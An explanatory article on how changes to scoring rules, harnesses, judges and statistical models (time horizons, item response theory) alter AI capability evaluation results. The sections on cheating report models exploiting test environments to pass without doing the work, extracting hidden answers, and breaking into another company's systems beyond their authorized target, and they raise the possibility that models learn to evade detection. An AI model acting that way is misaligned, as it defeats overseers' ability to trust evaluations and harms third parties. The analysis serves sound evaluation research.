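# Revising AI capability evaluations when scoring and measurement methods change

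## Capability evaluations and the ways their measurement can change

A capability evaluation suite is a set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that researchers use to estimate what an AI system can do. AI developers consult these estimates before releasing a model, and some have promised extra precautions once a model reaches a stated level. The estimates can change for reasons unrelated to the model. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates leading AI models, reduced a penalty term in its statistical analysis until it had no practical effect, and its main figures for recent models fell by up to 20%. The choice was easy because METR (2026) had found a clear mistake in its own method. In many other revisions, evaluators must choose among several methods that look defensible but give different results.

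### What a suite consists of

Evaluation suites for dangerous capabilities use different tasks for different dangers. In an autonomy suite, a model must finish long tasks without help, such as building or debugging software. In a cyber suite, it looks for weaknesses in programs or tries to break into simulated networks. A biological suite tests whether it could supply the knowledge and troubleshooting that a person working with a dangerous pathogen would need.

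METR's suite is an autonomy evaluation, though it includes some cybersecurity work. Each task is an *item*. Version 1.1 has 228 items, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It relies mainly on estimates for the rest.

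A language model only produces text, so it attempts the items through a *harness*, which consists of software, prompts, tools and budgets. METR tries out harnesses on a small development set, chooses one that suits the model, and then runs every task six times independently, with a limit on time and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for each run. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the model met the scoring program's criteria without doing the work, and correct the scores.

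A *score* is any number computed from those marks, whether the share of runs passed on one item or a summary of the whole suite. METR's summary is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the time horizon was about 12 hours after the March correction. This figure describes how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model can work alone, as people often assume and as METR (2026) clarified in a note on the measure's limits. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans.

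These 228 tasks matter mainly as evidence of a broader attribute. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 questions, which a reader takes as a sign of strong reasoning. Reasoning is the *construct* here, the unobserved attribute the test is meant to measure. For METR's suite, the construct is something like autonomy. More items and tighter error bars make a score more precise, but they don't show that it measures the construct, which is the question of construct validity.

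A *threshold* is a capability level at which a developer or government has said it will act. Anthropic has set one at the point where its AI helps it make two years' worth of progress in a single year. By then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining the company's claim that it had not yet reached this threshold. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's main evidence included the test scores of every model Anthropic had built. Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, even a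 modest revision of those scores could affect the judgment of whether Anthropic has reached it.

METR also evaluates models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR, 2025). According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, and AI companies compete to beat one another's scores.

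### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts everything that lies behind an observed score into one equation. Without the indices that he attaches to Y and ε, it reads:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

The work is a single-author preprint, and Costa does not fit the equation to data. He calls it an "accounting identity", meant to make the assumptions behind a trend explicit. The equation also assumes that the model has some ability θ that the suite can measure, and that error is additive.

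To illustrate the symbols with an invented task, suppose an agent has to find and repair a fault that sometimes makes an online shop's software lose an order when two customers buy at the same moment. A skilled programmer needs two hours to do this. The evaluators give a model ten attempts, and it passes five.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Y | the observed score | 5 passes in 10 |
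| m | the model | the model under test |
| b, v | the benchmark family and its version | an autonomy suite, first version |
| p | the prompting or agent protocol | a loop in which the model types commands and reads the output |
| r | the resource budget | two million tokens per run |
| j | the judge or scoring procedure | 20 hidden tests, all of which the repair must pass |
| t | the date of the observation | June |
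| θ | the model's ability, possibly several abilities | unknown |
| h | the function that turns ability into an expected score | unknown, and particular to this version of the suite |
| ε | error | the luck of these ten runs |

Suppose the evaluators now read through the runs. Two of the five failures ran out of tokens with the repair nearly complete. With twice the budget, both pass and the score rises to 7. The other three failures repaired the fault but broke a hidden test that required order numbers in an old format, which the instructions never mentioned. If the evaluators correct that test and keep the original budget, the score is 8. Two of the five passes repaired nothing, because the model had worked out what the tests would check and wrote code that returned the expected answers. If a judge counts these two runs as failures, the original score falls from 5 to 3. With all three changes,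 the score is again 8, so a reader who saw only the total could not tell whether the evaluators had made all three changes or only corrected the test.

The harness could also have affected the score, for instance by cutting off long error logs just before the line that held the clue. The score also varies by chance. If the model's true success rate is one half, the number of passes in ten attempts has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a new set of runs could easily give 4 or 6 passes with nothing changed. In all these cases θ stays the same. It would change only if the developer altered the model offered under the same name, which is one reason to record the date.

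METR calculates a model's time horizon from these marks by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Costa treats the horizons as the scores, which makes the curve-fitting part of the suite's version. It is better to keep the curve-fitting separate, because METR's March correction changed the horizons without changing the pass marks, the tasks or the version number. The invented task can also show how a horizon changes while the marks stay the same. If a second programmer repairs the shop's software in eight hours, METR's practice of taking the geometric mean of successful times would put the task at four hours instead of two (the square root of 2 × 8). The model's five passes would then count as performance on a four-hour task, and its estimated horizon would go up.

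### The four things that evaluators can revise

The makers of a suite can change the rule for success, the items, the statistical model or the construct.

The judge *j* in the equation is the rule for success. Evaluators may require a complete solution or give partial credit, and they may have a program or a person do the scoring. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. If evaluators have kept records of old runs, they can often apply a new rule without running the models again.

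Changing the items creates a new version *v*. Version 1.1 of METR's suite, announced in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR also changed or dropped tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. Evaluators who drop an item only need to recalculate the results, but if they add one, they need to run the old models on it, which they can do only if the developers still offer those models.

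The statistical model turns marks into the published figure, and anyone who has the marks can replace that model, which can change what the figure means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without any new runs. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian let the data determine the shape of this relationship and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On his reading, an AI system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

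Revising the construct changes what θ stands for. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), may be an example. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

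Such a suite may measure something new, or it may measure autonomy better than before. If judgement in research is a separate construct, the old scores keep their meaning and the new suite adds a second measure. If judgement was always part of autonomy, the old suite left out something that models are bad at, so its scores overstated their autonomy. We can't tell which is true from the scores, because nothing in the data identifies the construct that θ represents.

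Harness and budget can change a score as much as any of these four. But evaluators commonly adjust them from one model to the next, as METR does when it picks a harness, so they are part of a test's conditions even when nobody has revised the suite. The changes also happen together. For version 1.1, METR changed its items and moved to different software for running its agents at the same time.

### Why suites need revision, and what it costs

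A suite that is left unchanged becomes less informative as models improve. Eventually the strongest models pass nearly every item, a state known as saturation, and the suite no longer sets an upper bound on their ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because, without enough tasks that the model fails, little in the data rules out a very high figure. Version 1.1 had lowered the upper end of the interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Yet in a progress report for February 2026, the month after that release, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

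Saturation also makes faulty items more damaging. A test that requires something the instructions omit will fail a strong model as readily as a weak one, so faulty items account for a growing share of failures as the genuine ones disappear. Statistical estimates also become more sensitive to the analyst's assumptions, because few tasks constrain the fitted curve near the upper edge of the suite.

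The first problem with revision is that it disrupts the trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a newsletter essay of May 2025, complained that each saturated benchmark is replaced by a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old, so no long-term trend can be drawn. The time horizon was meant to solve this by placing all tasks on one scale, the time they take humans. It has only partly succeeded. METR described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition" when it released version 1.1. Costa compared seven models that had horizons on both versions and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to somewhat more than a doubling on the new one.

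The other drawback is that the method leaves room for choice. METR tried reasonable alternatives to its own curve, and some lowered the horizons of recent models by as much as 35%. Counting only the tasks that METR has kept private lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Other choices raise horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's task times leave out, and found horizons 28 to 47% higher. An AI wrote practically all the code for that reanalysis, so the exact figures need checking by someone else.

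METR notes that the alternatives it tried generally stay inside its confidence intervals. This is somewhat reassuring, but the intervals are so wide that quite different results can fit inside them, and an analyst who wanted a higher or lower number could find a respectable method that gives it. The choice of method seems to affect the speed of progress less than the level. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler ran. However, the doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

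## Changing the rule for what counts as success

In June 2026, METR obtained three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of runs on version 1.1 of its suite, and the longest was more than 20 times the shortest (METR, 2026). METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same harness, so the result depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

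### Three ways to count a cheated run

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR uses language models and a keyword search to flag runs that may have passed by cheating, and its staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. If cheating goes unflagged, the run still counts as a pass.

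Suppose that in METR's six runs of one task, a model succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 1 in 6 if the cheated runs count as failures, 1 in 3 if METR discards them and 4 in 6 if they count as successes. Over many tasks, such differences move the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
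|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the model completes by permitted means? |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well would the model do if it never cheated? |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given | How long are the tasks that the model can pass by any means? |

The standard rule treats a model that cheated as if it could not have done the task, which may be unfair because the model may have taken a shortcut only because there was one. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids this, but it assumes that without cheating the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the honest runs. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have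 been the most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, which may not hold when cheats count as successes. An exploit that reveals the answer may be no harder to find in a 20-hour task than in a 1-hour task, so the 270-hour figure is weak evidence of how long a task the model could complete.

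METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two are far above 16 hours, the limit of the range in which it trusts the suite. The 11.3-hour figure is within that range but depends on the reviewers having caught the cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so rewording an instruction could change a model's measured horizon without changing its ability. The interval does not reflect this sensitivity. Under the standard rule it ends at 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates, whereas most of the alternative curves METR had tried earlier stayed within its intervals.

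Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. At 71 hours it would have been far ahead. METR used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the level of AI self-improvement that OpenAI classes as Critical. This is probably right, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, which is the case an evaluation most needs to catch. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

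### Partial credit

METR's dispute is about which runs should count as passes. Evaluators can also give partial credit. Suppose two models each attempt four simulated break-ins, each with five steps. Model A completes two break-ins and no steps in the other two. Model B completes one break-in and four of the five steps in each of the other three.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: all five steps or nothing | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
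| Partial: one point per step | 10 of 20 (50%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

Model A scores higher under the binary rule, and Model B scores higher under partial credit. Model A is more dangerous if the models act alone, but someone who can supply the missing step would do better with Model B.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, has a more elaborate form of partial credit, and its makers changed the rule within weeks of launch. It is not a test of dangerous capabilities. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, originally scored each completed level as

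$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* the number taken by the second-best of about ten human testers. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level, where a linear rule would give 50%. ARC Prize squared the ratio because it thought the linear rule too generous to inefficient play. Later levels also carry more weight than earlier ones.

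On April 14, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach however well someone played afterwards, so a baseline set by one of the best runs partly rewarded luck. The old cap also gave no credit for beating the baseline, so a player who beat it easily on every level but one still ended below 100%.

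This change can have a large effect on one level. If the second-best person took 10 actions, the median person 20 and the AI 40, the AI's score rises from about 6% to 25%. Overall, ARC Prize reported an increase of half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The March and April versions of its paper give these scores for the models available at launch:

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
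| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, but the new rule may not be the only reason. GPT-5.4's score went down, and raising the baseline and the cap can't lower the score of an unchanged run. Rounding doesn't explain the drop either, since 0.26 would round to 0.3. Something else must have differed between the two tables, perhaps the runs or the games. ARC Prize issued new versions of 15 of the 25 public games in the same update, but the table comes from a separate set of 55 semi-private games.

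The ranking was fragile in any case, because the gap between Gemini and Claude was about 0.12% of the total. Under the March paper's weights, that is the value of the introductory level of a single game, which counts for 1/15 of that game.

The launch announcement also applied different rules to people and machines when it said that humans can solve 100% of the games while leading AI systems score below 1%. The human figure means that at least two testers completed each game, however many actions they took. ARC Prize's data on the public games show that people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. People were clearly far better than the AI systems of March 2026, but by less than the gap between the two headline figures.

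### The same model in two harnesses

Changing the harness can affect scores more than any of this, even when the scoring formula stays fixed. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but when the setting is the same, the gap still ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low one.

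The harnesses differ in what they keep available to the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations instead of relying on the notes alone.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later runs of Astra were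 consistent with this result.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed for such games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness, because the human insight built into the harness didn't carry over. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, later distinguished harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark from general settings that any customer can use. He accepts the general settings. OpenAI's two settings are of this kind, so the early tests are not an argument against them.

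ARC Prize nevertheless treats the Standard harness as its like-for-like comparison. It argues that every model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve the games, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions. But the same interface can disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it could hurt them more than it hurts models that rely on written notes. However, if every company chooses its own memory system, the scores measure whole products and reveal less about the models. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems the best solution.

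Readers still have to check the labels to see which harness produced each score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* showed that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself published, used scores from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

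### Replacing the judge

When no simple program can check the work, evaluators often have a language model judge it. If they replace that judge, the same answers may get different marks. The more often the two judges disagree, the more the total score can change. If they agree on 90 of 100 answers, their totals can differ by at most 10 points, and will be equal if the disagreements cancel out.

Judges can also agree often by chance. Two judges who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so 85% agreement would be only slightly better than chance. Statisticians therefore use measures that correct for chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found no such measure in 26 of them. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share across the whole field may differ.

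Caban's survey also shows how changing the judge can change a result. He and three language models from different developers classified the same 55 papers. They largely agreed on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected measure. But when they judged whether the measure suited the study's design, the share of papers with a missing, incomplete or unsuitable measure ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the rater. This evidence is indirect, because the raters, one of them human, were classifying research papers rather than answers from a model under test. There is less evidence on the judges used in actual evaluation suites. Of the four agent benchmarks Caban examined, three use a fixed rule. The fourth relies partly on a language model, and he found no published comparison of that model with human graders.

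Some suites also use a language model to play the customer the agent must help. Caban cites an experiment in which changing that model shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Such a change alters the conversations themselves, so evaluators can't correct for it by rescoring the old answers.

### Choosing a rule for danger

METR's standard rule makes sense if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, because code that returns the expected answer without doing the work is useless to a researcher. But if the worry is that a model will escape its restrictions or break into other people's computers, the cheated runs may be the most important evidence in the suite. A model that extracts hidden source code has got past a barrier, but under the standard rule it scores the same as a model that gave up. If two models are equally good at honest work, the one that breaks the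 rules more often will tend to get a shorter time horizon and therefore look safer.

Counting cheating runs as successes doesn't solve this, because the time horizon would still be measured in hours of honest human work. A better rule would give each run two marks, one for whether the model did the task and one for whether it got around a restriction, with a note of how difficult the restriction was to get around. METR's reviewers already have to read the flagged runs, so they already do much of the work this would require.

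The choice of harness also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A standard interface is useful for comparing models, but someone who wants to do harm will use whatever setup works best. An estimate of danger should therefore come from the strongest harness such a person could plausibly obtain. If ARC-AGI-3 were a test of a dangerous skill, the 62.7% score would badly understate what users could get Astra to do.

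OpenAI has begun to measure rule-breaking separately. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and Astra may well be capable of the same attacks. Astra's result is also ambiguous as evidence of good behaviour. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

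## Item response theory and what it changes in a score

After marking the runs, evaluators usually report the share that passed. This treats every item alike, although some items are much harder than others and some provide almost no information about the model. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams, uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate a model's underlying ability. Switching from pass rates to IRT can change how models rank even when all the marks stay the same.

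### From marks to ability

In the two-parameter version of IRT, the chance that an AI model with ability θ passes an item is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability θ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item.

The parameter *a* is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If *a* is 0.5, a model one unit below the item's difficulty passes 38% of the time and a model one unit above it passes 62% of the time. If *a* is 2, the figures are 12% and 88%. An item can have low discrimination because passing it is largely luck or because it requires a skill that the rest of the suite doesn't test.

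The Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination, so that P = σ(θ − b). Psychometricians call it the Rasch model or the one-parameter model.

These formulas use only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and in the two-parameter model the unit is too. Analysts usually set both by assuming that the abilities of the tested models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the sample. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a set of tutorial slides from 2024, warns that this is circular, because a system's ability depends on which other systems the analyst included. This is awkward for a suite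 with a fixed danger threshold, because if stronger models join the sample and the analyst fits everything again, an old model's ability goes down even though its marks are the same.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose a test has four items, all with difficulty 0. Three have a discrimination of 0.5 and the fourth has a discrimination of 2. Model A passes the first three and fails the fourth, while model B passes only the fourth.

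| | Items with a = 0.5 | Item with a = 2 | Passes | Sum of a over passed items | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.21 |
| Model B | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.21 |

Model A leads by count, and model B leads under the two-parameter model. To see why, write each mark as *x*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of a model's marks is

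$$\log L(\theta) = \theta \sum_j a_j x_j \;-\; \sum_j a_j b_j x_j \;-\; \sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{a_j(\theta - b_j)}\right)$$

The estimate of θ is the value that maximizes this expression. The second term doesn't contain θ, and the third doesn't contain the marks, so the marks affect the estimate only through the sum in the first term, which adds up the discriminations of the passed items. The model with the larger sum gets the higher ability estimate.

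Difficulty does not affect this ranking when two models attempt the same items. Passing a hard item counts no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination, although people often expect IRT to give extra credit for hard items. In the Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination, so the ranking is the same as ranking by the number of passes. *AI Measurement Science*, the Stanford textbook, attributes the Rasch model's special status to the fact that the number of passes contains all the information about ability in the marks.

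Difficulty matters when models attempt different items. Suppose model C attempts ten tasks of difficulty −1 and passes eight, while model D attempts ten tasks of difficulty 1 and passes five. Model C has the better pass rate, but the Rasch model gives it an ability of about 0.4 and gives model D an ability of 1. This adjustment for difficulty is probably the strongest practical reason to use IRT, because evaluators rarely have every model's results on every task. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) supports using IRT in such cases. In its simulations, simple averages went wrong when many results were missing and the items differed widely in difficulty, while IRT recovered the true abilities. However, the simulated results came from a two-parameter IRT model, which favoured IRT, as the paper acknowledges.

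IRT also gives a measure of how much each item contributes to the estimate. In the two-parameter model, the information from an item is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 provides 1/16, so replacing the stronger item would take sixteen of the weaker ones. In the four-item test, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.9, more than twice the gap of 0.4 between the models. The example shows how the weighting works, but four items are too few to establish that B is better.

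The formula also implies that ability estimates become less precise as a benchmark saturates. With 100 items of discrimination 1, a model that has a 50% chance of answering each correctly gets an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.2. For a model with a 99% chance on each, the standard error is about 1.

### Estimating everything from the same table

Evaluators know only the marks, so they have to estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. These estimates depend on each other, since an item counts as hard if able models fail it and a model counts as able if it passes hard items. They can still be estimated because there are far more marks than unknowns. With 192 models and 500 items, the two-parameter model has about 1,200 numbers to estimate from 96,000 marks.

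The most direct method, which *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes, is to search for the abilities and item parameters that jointly make the observed marks most probable. A more common method is marginal maximum likelihood, which sets the individual abilities aside at first:

1. The analyst starts with a guess at the difficulty and discrimination of every item.
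2. For each AI model, the program works out how probable each possible ability is, given the model's marks and the assumed normal distribution.
3. It then finds the item parameters that best explain the marks, averaging over those possible abilities.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the item parameters stop changing.
5. Finally, it holds the item parameters fixed and estimates each model's ability.

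This becomes slow with large data sets, so the IRT software library presented in *py-irt* (2022) uses variational inference, a faster method that approximates the exact calculation.

Some items have no finite estimate for discrimination or difficulty. If the five strongest models pass an item and all the others fail, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If every model fails an item, its estimated difficulty also grows without limit. Analysts control extreme discrimination estimates by adding priors, which are assumptions that pull extreme values towards more typical ones, and they usually drop items that every model fails.

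### Two theories of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that counting correct answers and IRT are different theories of what it means to be capable, not more and less accurate ways of computing the same score. Counting belongs to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Under that theory, a model's capability is its average performance on the questions, and every question is an equally good sample of it. In IRT, capability is an unobserved trait that produces the answers. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in capability if they fail different questions, as long as the questions differ in discrimination.

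Jo and Wilson's argument implies that an evaluator who moves from counting passes to IRT changes the quantity reported, which seems correct. A pass rate of 50% is a model's result on a set of tasks and doesn't depend on other models. An ability of 0.4 is an inference about the model's underlying ability, so it depends on the IRT formula being roughly right and on which models were used to estimate the items' properties.

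Weighting items by discrimination reduces the influence of noisy items, on which a pass is weak evidence. But IRT can't distinguish a noisy item from one that measures a different skill. Suppose a suite has 90 programming tasks and 10 tasks in which the AI must avoid detection by a monitor. If skill at avoiding detection is only weakly related to programming skill, the two-parameter model will assign the ten tasks low discriminations and give them little weight, even if they are the most dangerous tasks in the suite. Counting passes would give them a tenth of the weight. An evaluator could instead estimate two abilities, but then someone has to decide how to combine them.

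Jo and Wilson also describe theories that don't reduce capability to one number. In a cognitive diagnostic model, each item requires certain skills, and a system either has a skill or lacks it. In one version, a system needs all of the skills an item involves. This might suit cyberattacks, where a system that can find a flaw but can't exploit it may achieve nothing. The drawback is that someone must specify in advance which skills each task needs.

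All of these theories treat errors as random once ability is accounted for, which is often false for AI. Rewording a question or changing a setting can shift a model's performance systematically, and neither a count of correct answers nor an ability estimate corrects for that. Jo and Wilson don't think any of the theories is strictly better. For a suite of dangerous tasks, it seems sensible to publish the pass rates alongside any IRT estimate, so readers can see how the weighting affects the results.

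A related dispute within IRT is whether to revise the items or the statistical model when the two don't fit. *AI Measurement Science* contrasts a prescriptive approach, associated with Rasch, with a descriptive one. The prescriptive approach treats equal discrimination as a standard that items should meet, so a test maker repairs or removes those that don't. In the descriptive approach, the analyst keeps the items and adds parameters until the model fits.

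### Accuracy on a test and accuracy beyond it

Even a plain pass rate can refer to two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

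Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks every time it tries them and fails the other 50 every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with no uncertainty. But if the 100 tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, its accuracy on the whole set, called generalized accuracy, could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

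If evaluators replace half the tasks in a suite with new ones drawn from the same population, they change what benchmark accuracy measures but not what generalized accuracy measures. If the new tasks are of a different kind, they change both.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences. These are closely related to IRT. They estimate a capability for each AI model and treat item difficulties as random draws from a distribution. For 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave much the same accuracies as simple averaging but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which the method provides some ways to check.

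Item response theory can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question, which an average score combines. The tested models scored roughly 83% on both table-reading questions and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, models were fairly consistent when they repeated the same question, and most of the variation was between questions. On the logic questions, they more often passed a question on one attempt and failed it on another. This difference could matter a lot for a dangerous task, because an attacker who can retry will eventually succeed at something the model manages one time in five, but not at something it always fails.

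Generalized accuracy is harder to define for dangerous capabilities than for exam questions. Nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks to sample from, and test makers choose tasks they can build and score. An interval for generalized accuracy is meaningful only to the extent that these tasks resemble a random draw from the attacks we care about.

### A test on 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items and up to 192 language models. The benchmarks measure behaviour rather than capability, and in most of them a pass means that the model refused a harmful request. But the statistical problems are the same as in a capability suite, and few capability suites have results from so many models.

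They first removed items that went unanswered or on which every model got the same mark, which left 5,067 items. This is reasonable for comparing the models in the sample. But in a suite of dangerous tasks, it would remove the tasks that no model can do yet, which are the best evidence of what remains out of reach. A simple fraction of tasks solved keeps them in the denominator.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tested whether the items on each benchmark could share a single discrimination, as in the Rasch model. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected this on all eight benchmarks, and the estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each. The BIC, which penalises each extra parameter, favoured equal discrimination on seven of the eight. The researchers attribute this to the size of the penalty when separate discriminations add hundreds of parameters and only about 170 AI models took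 the tests. Together, the results suggest that the items do differ in discrimination, but 170 models may be too few to show by how much.

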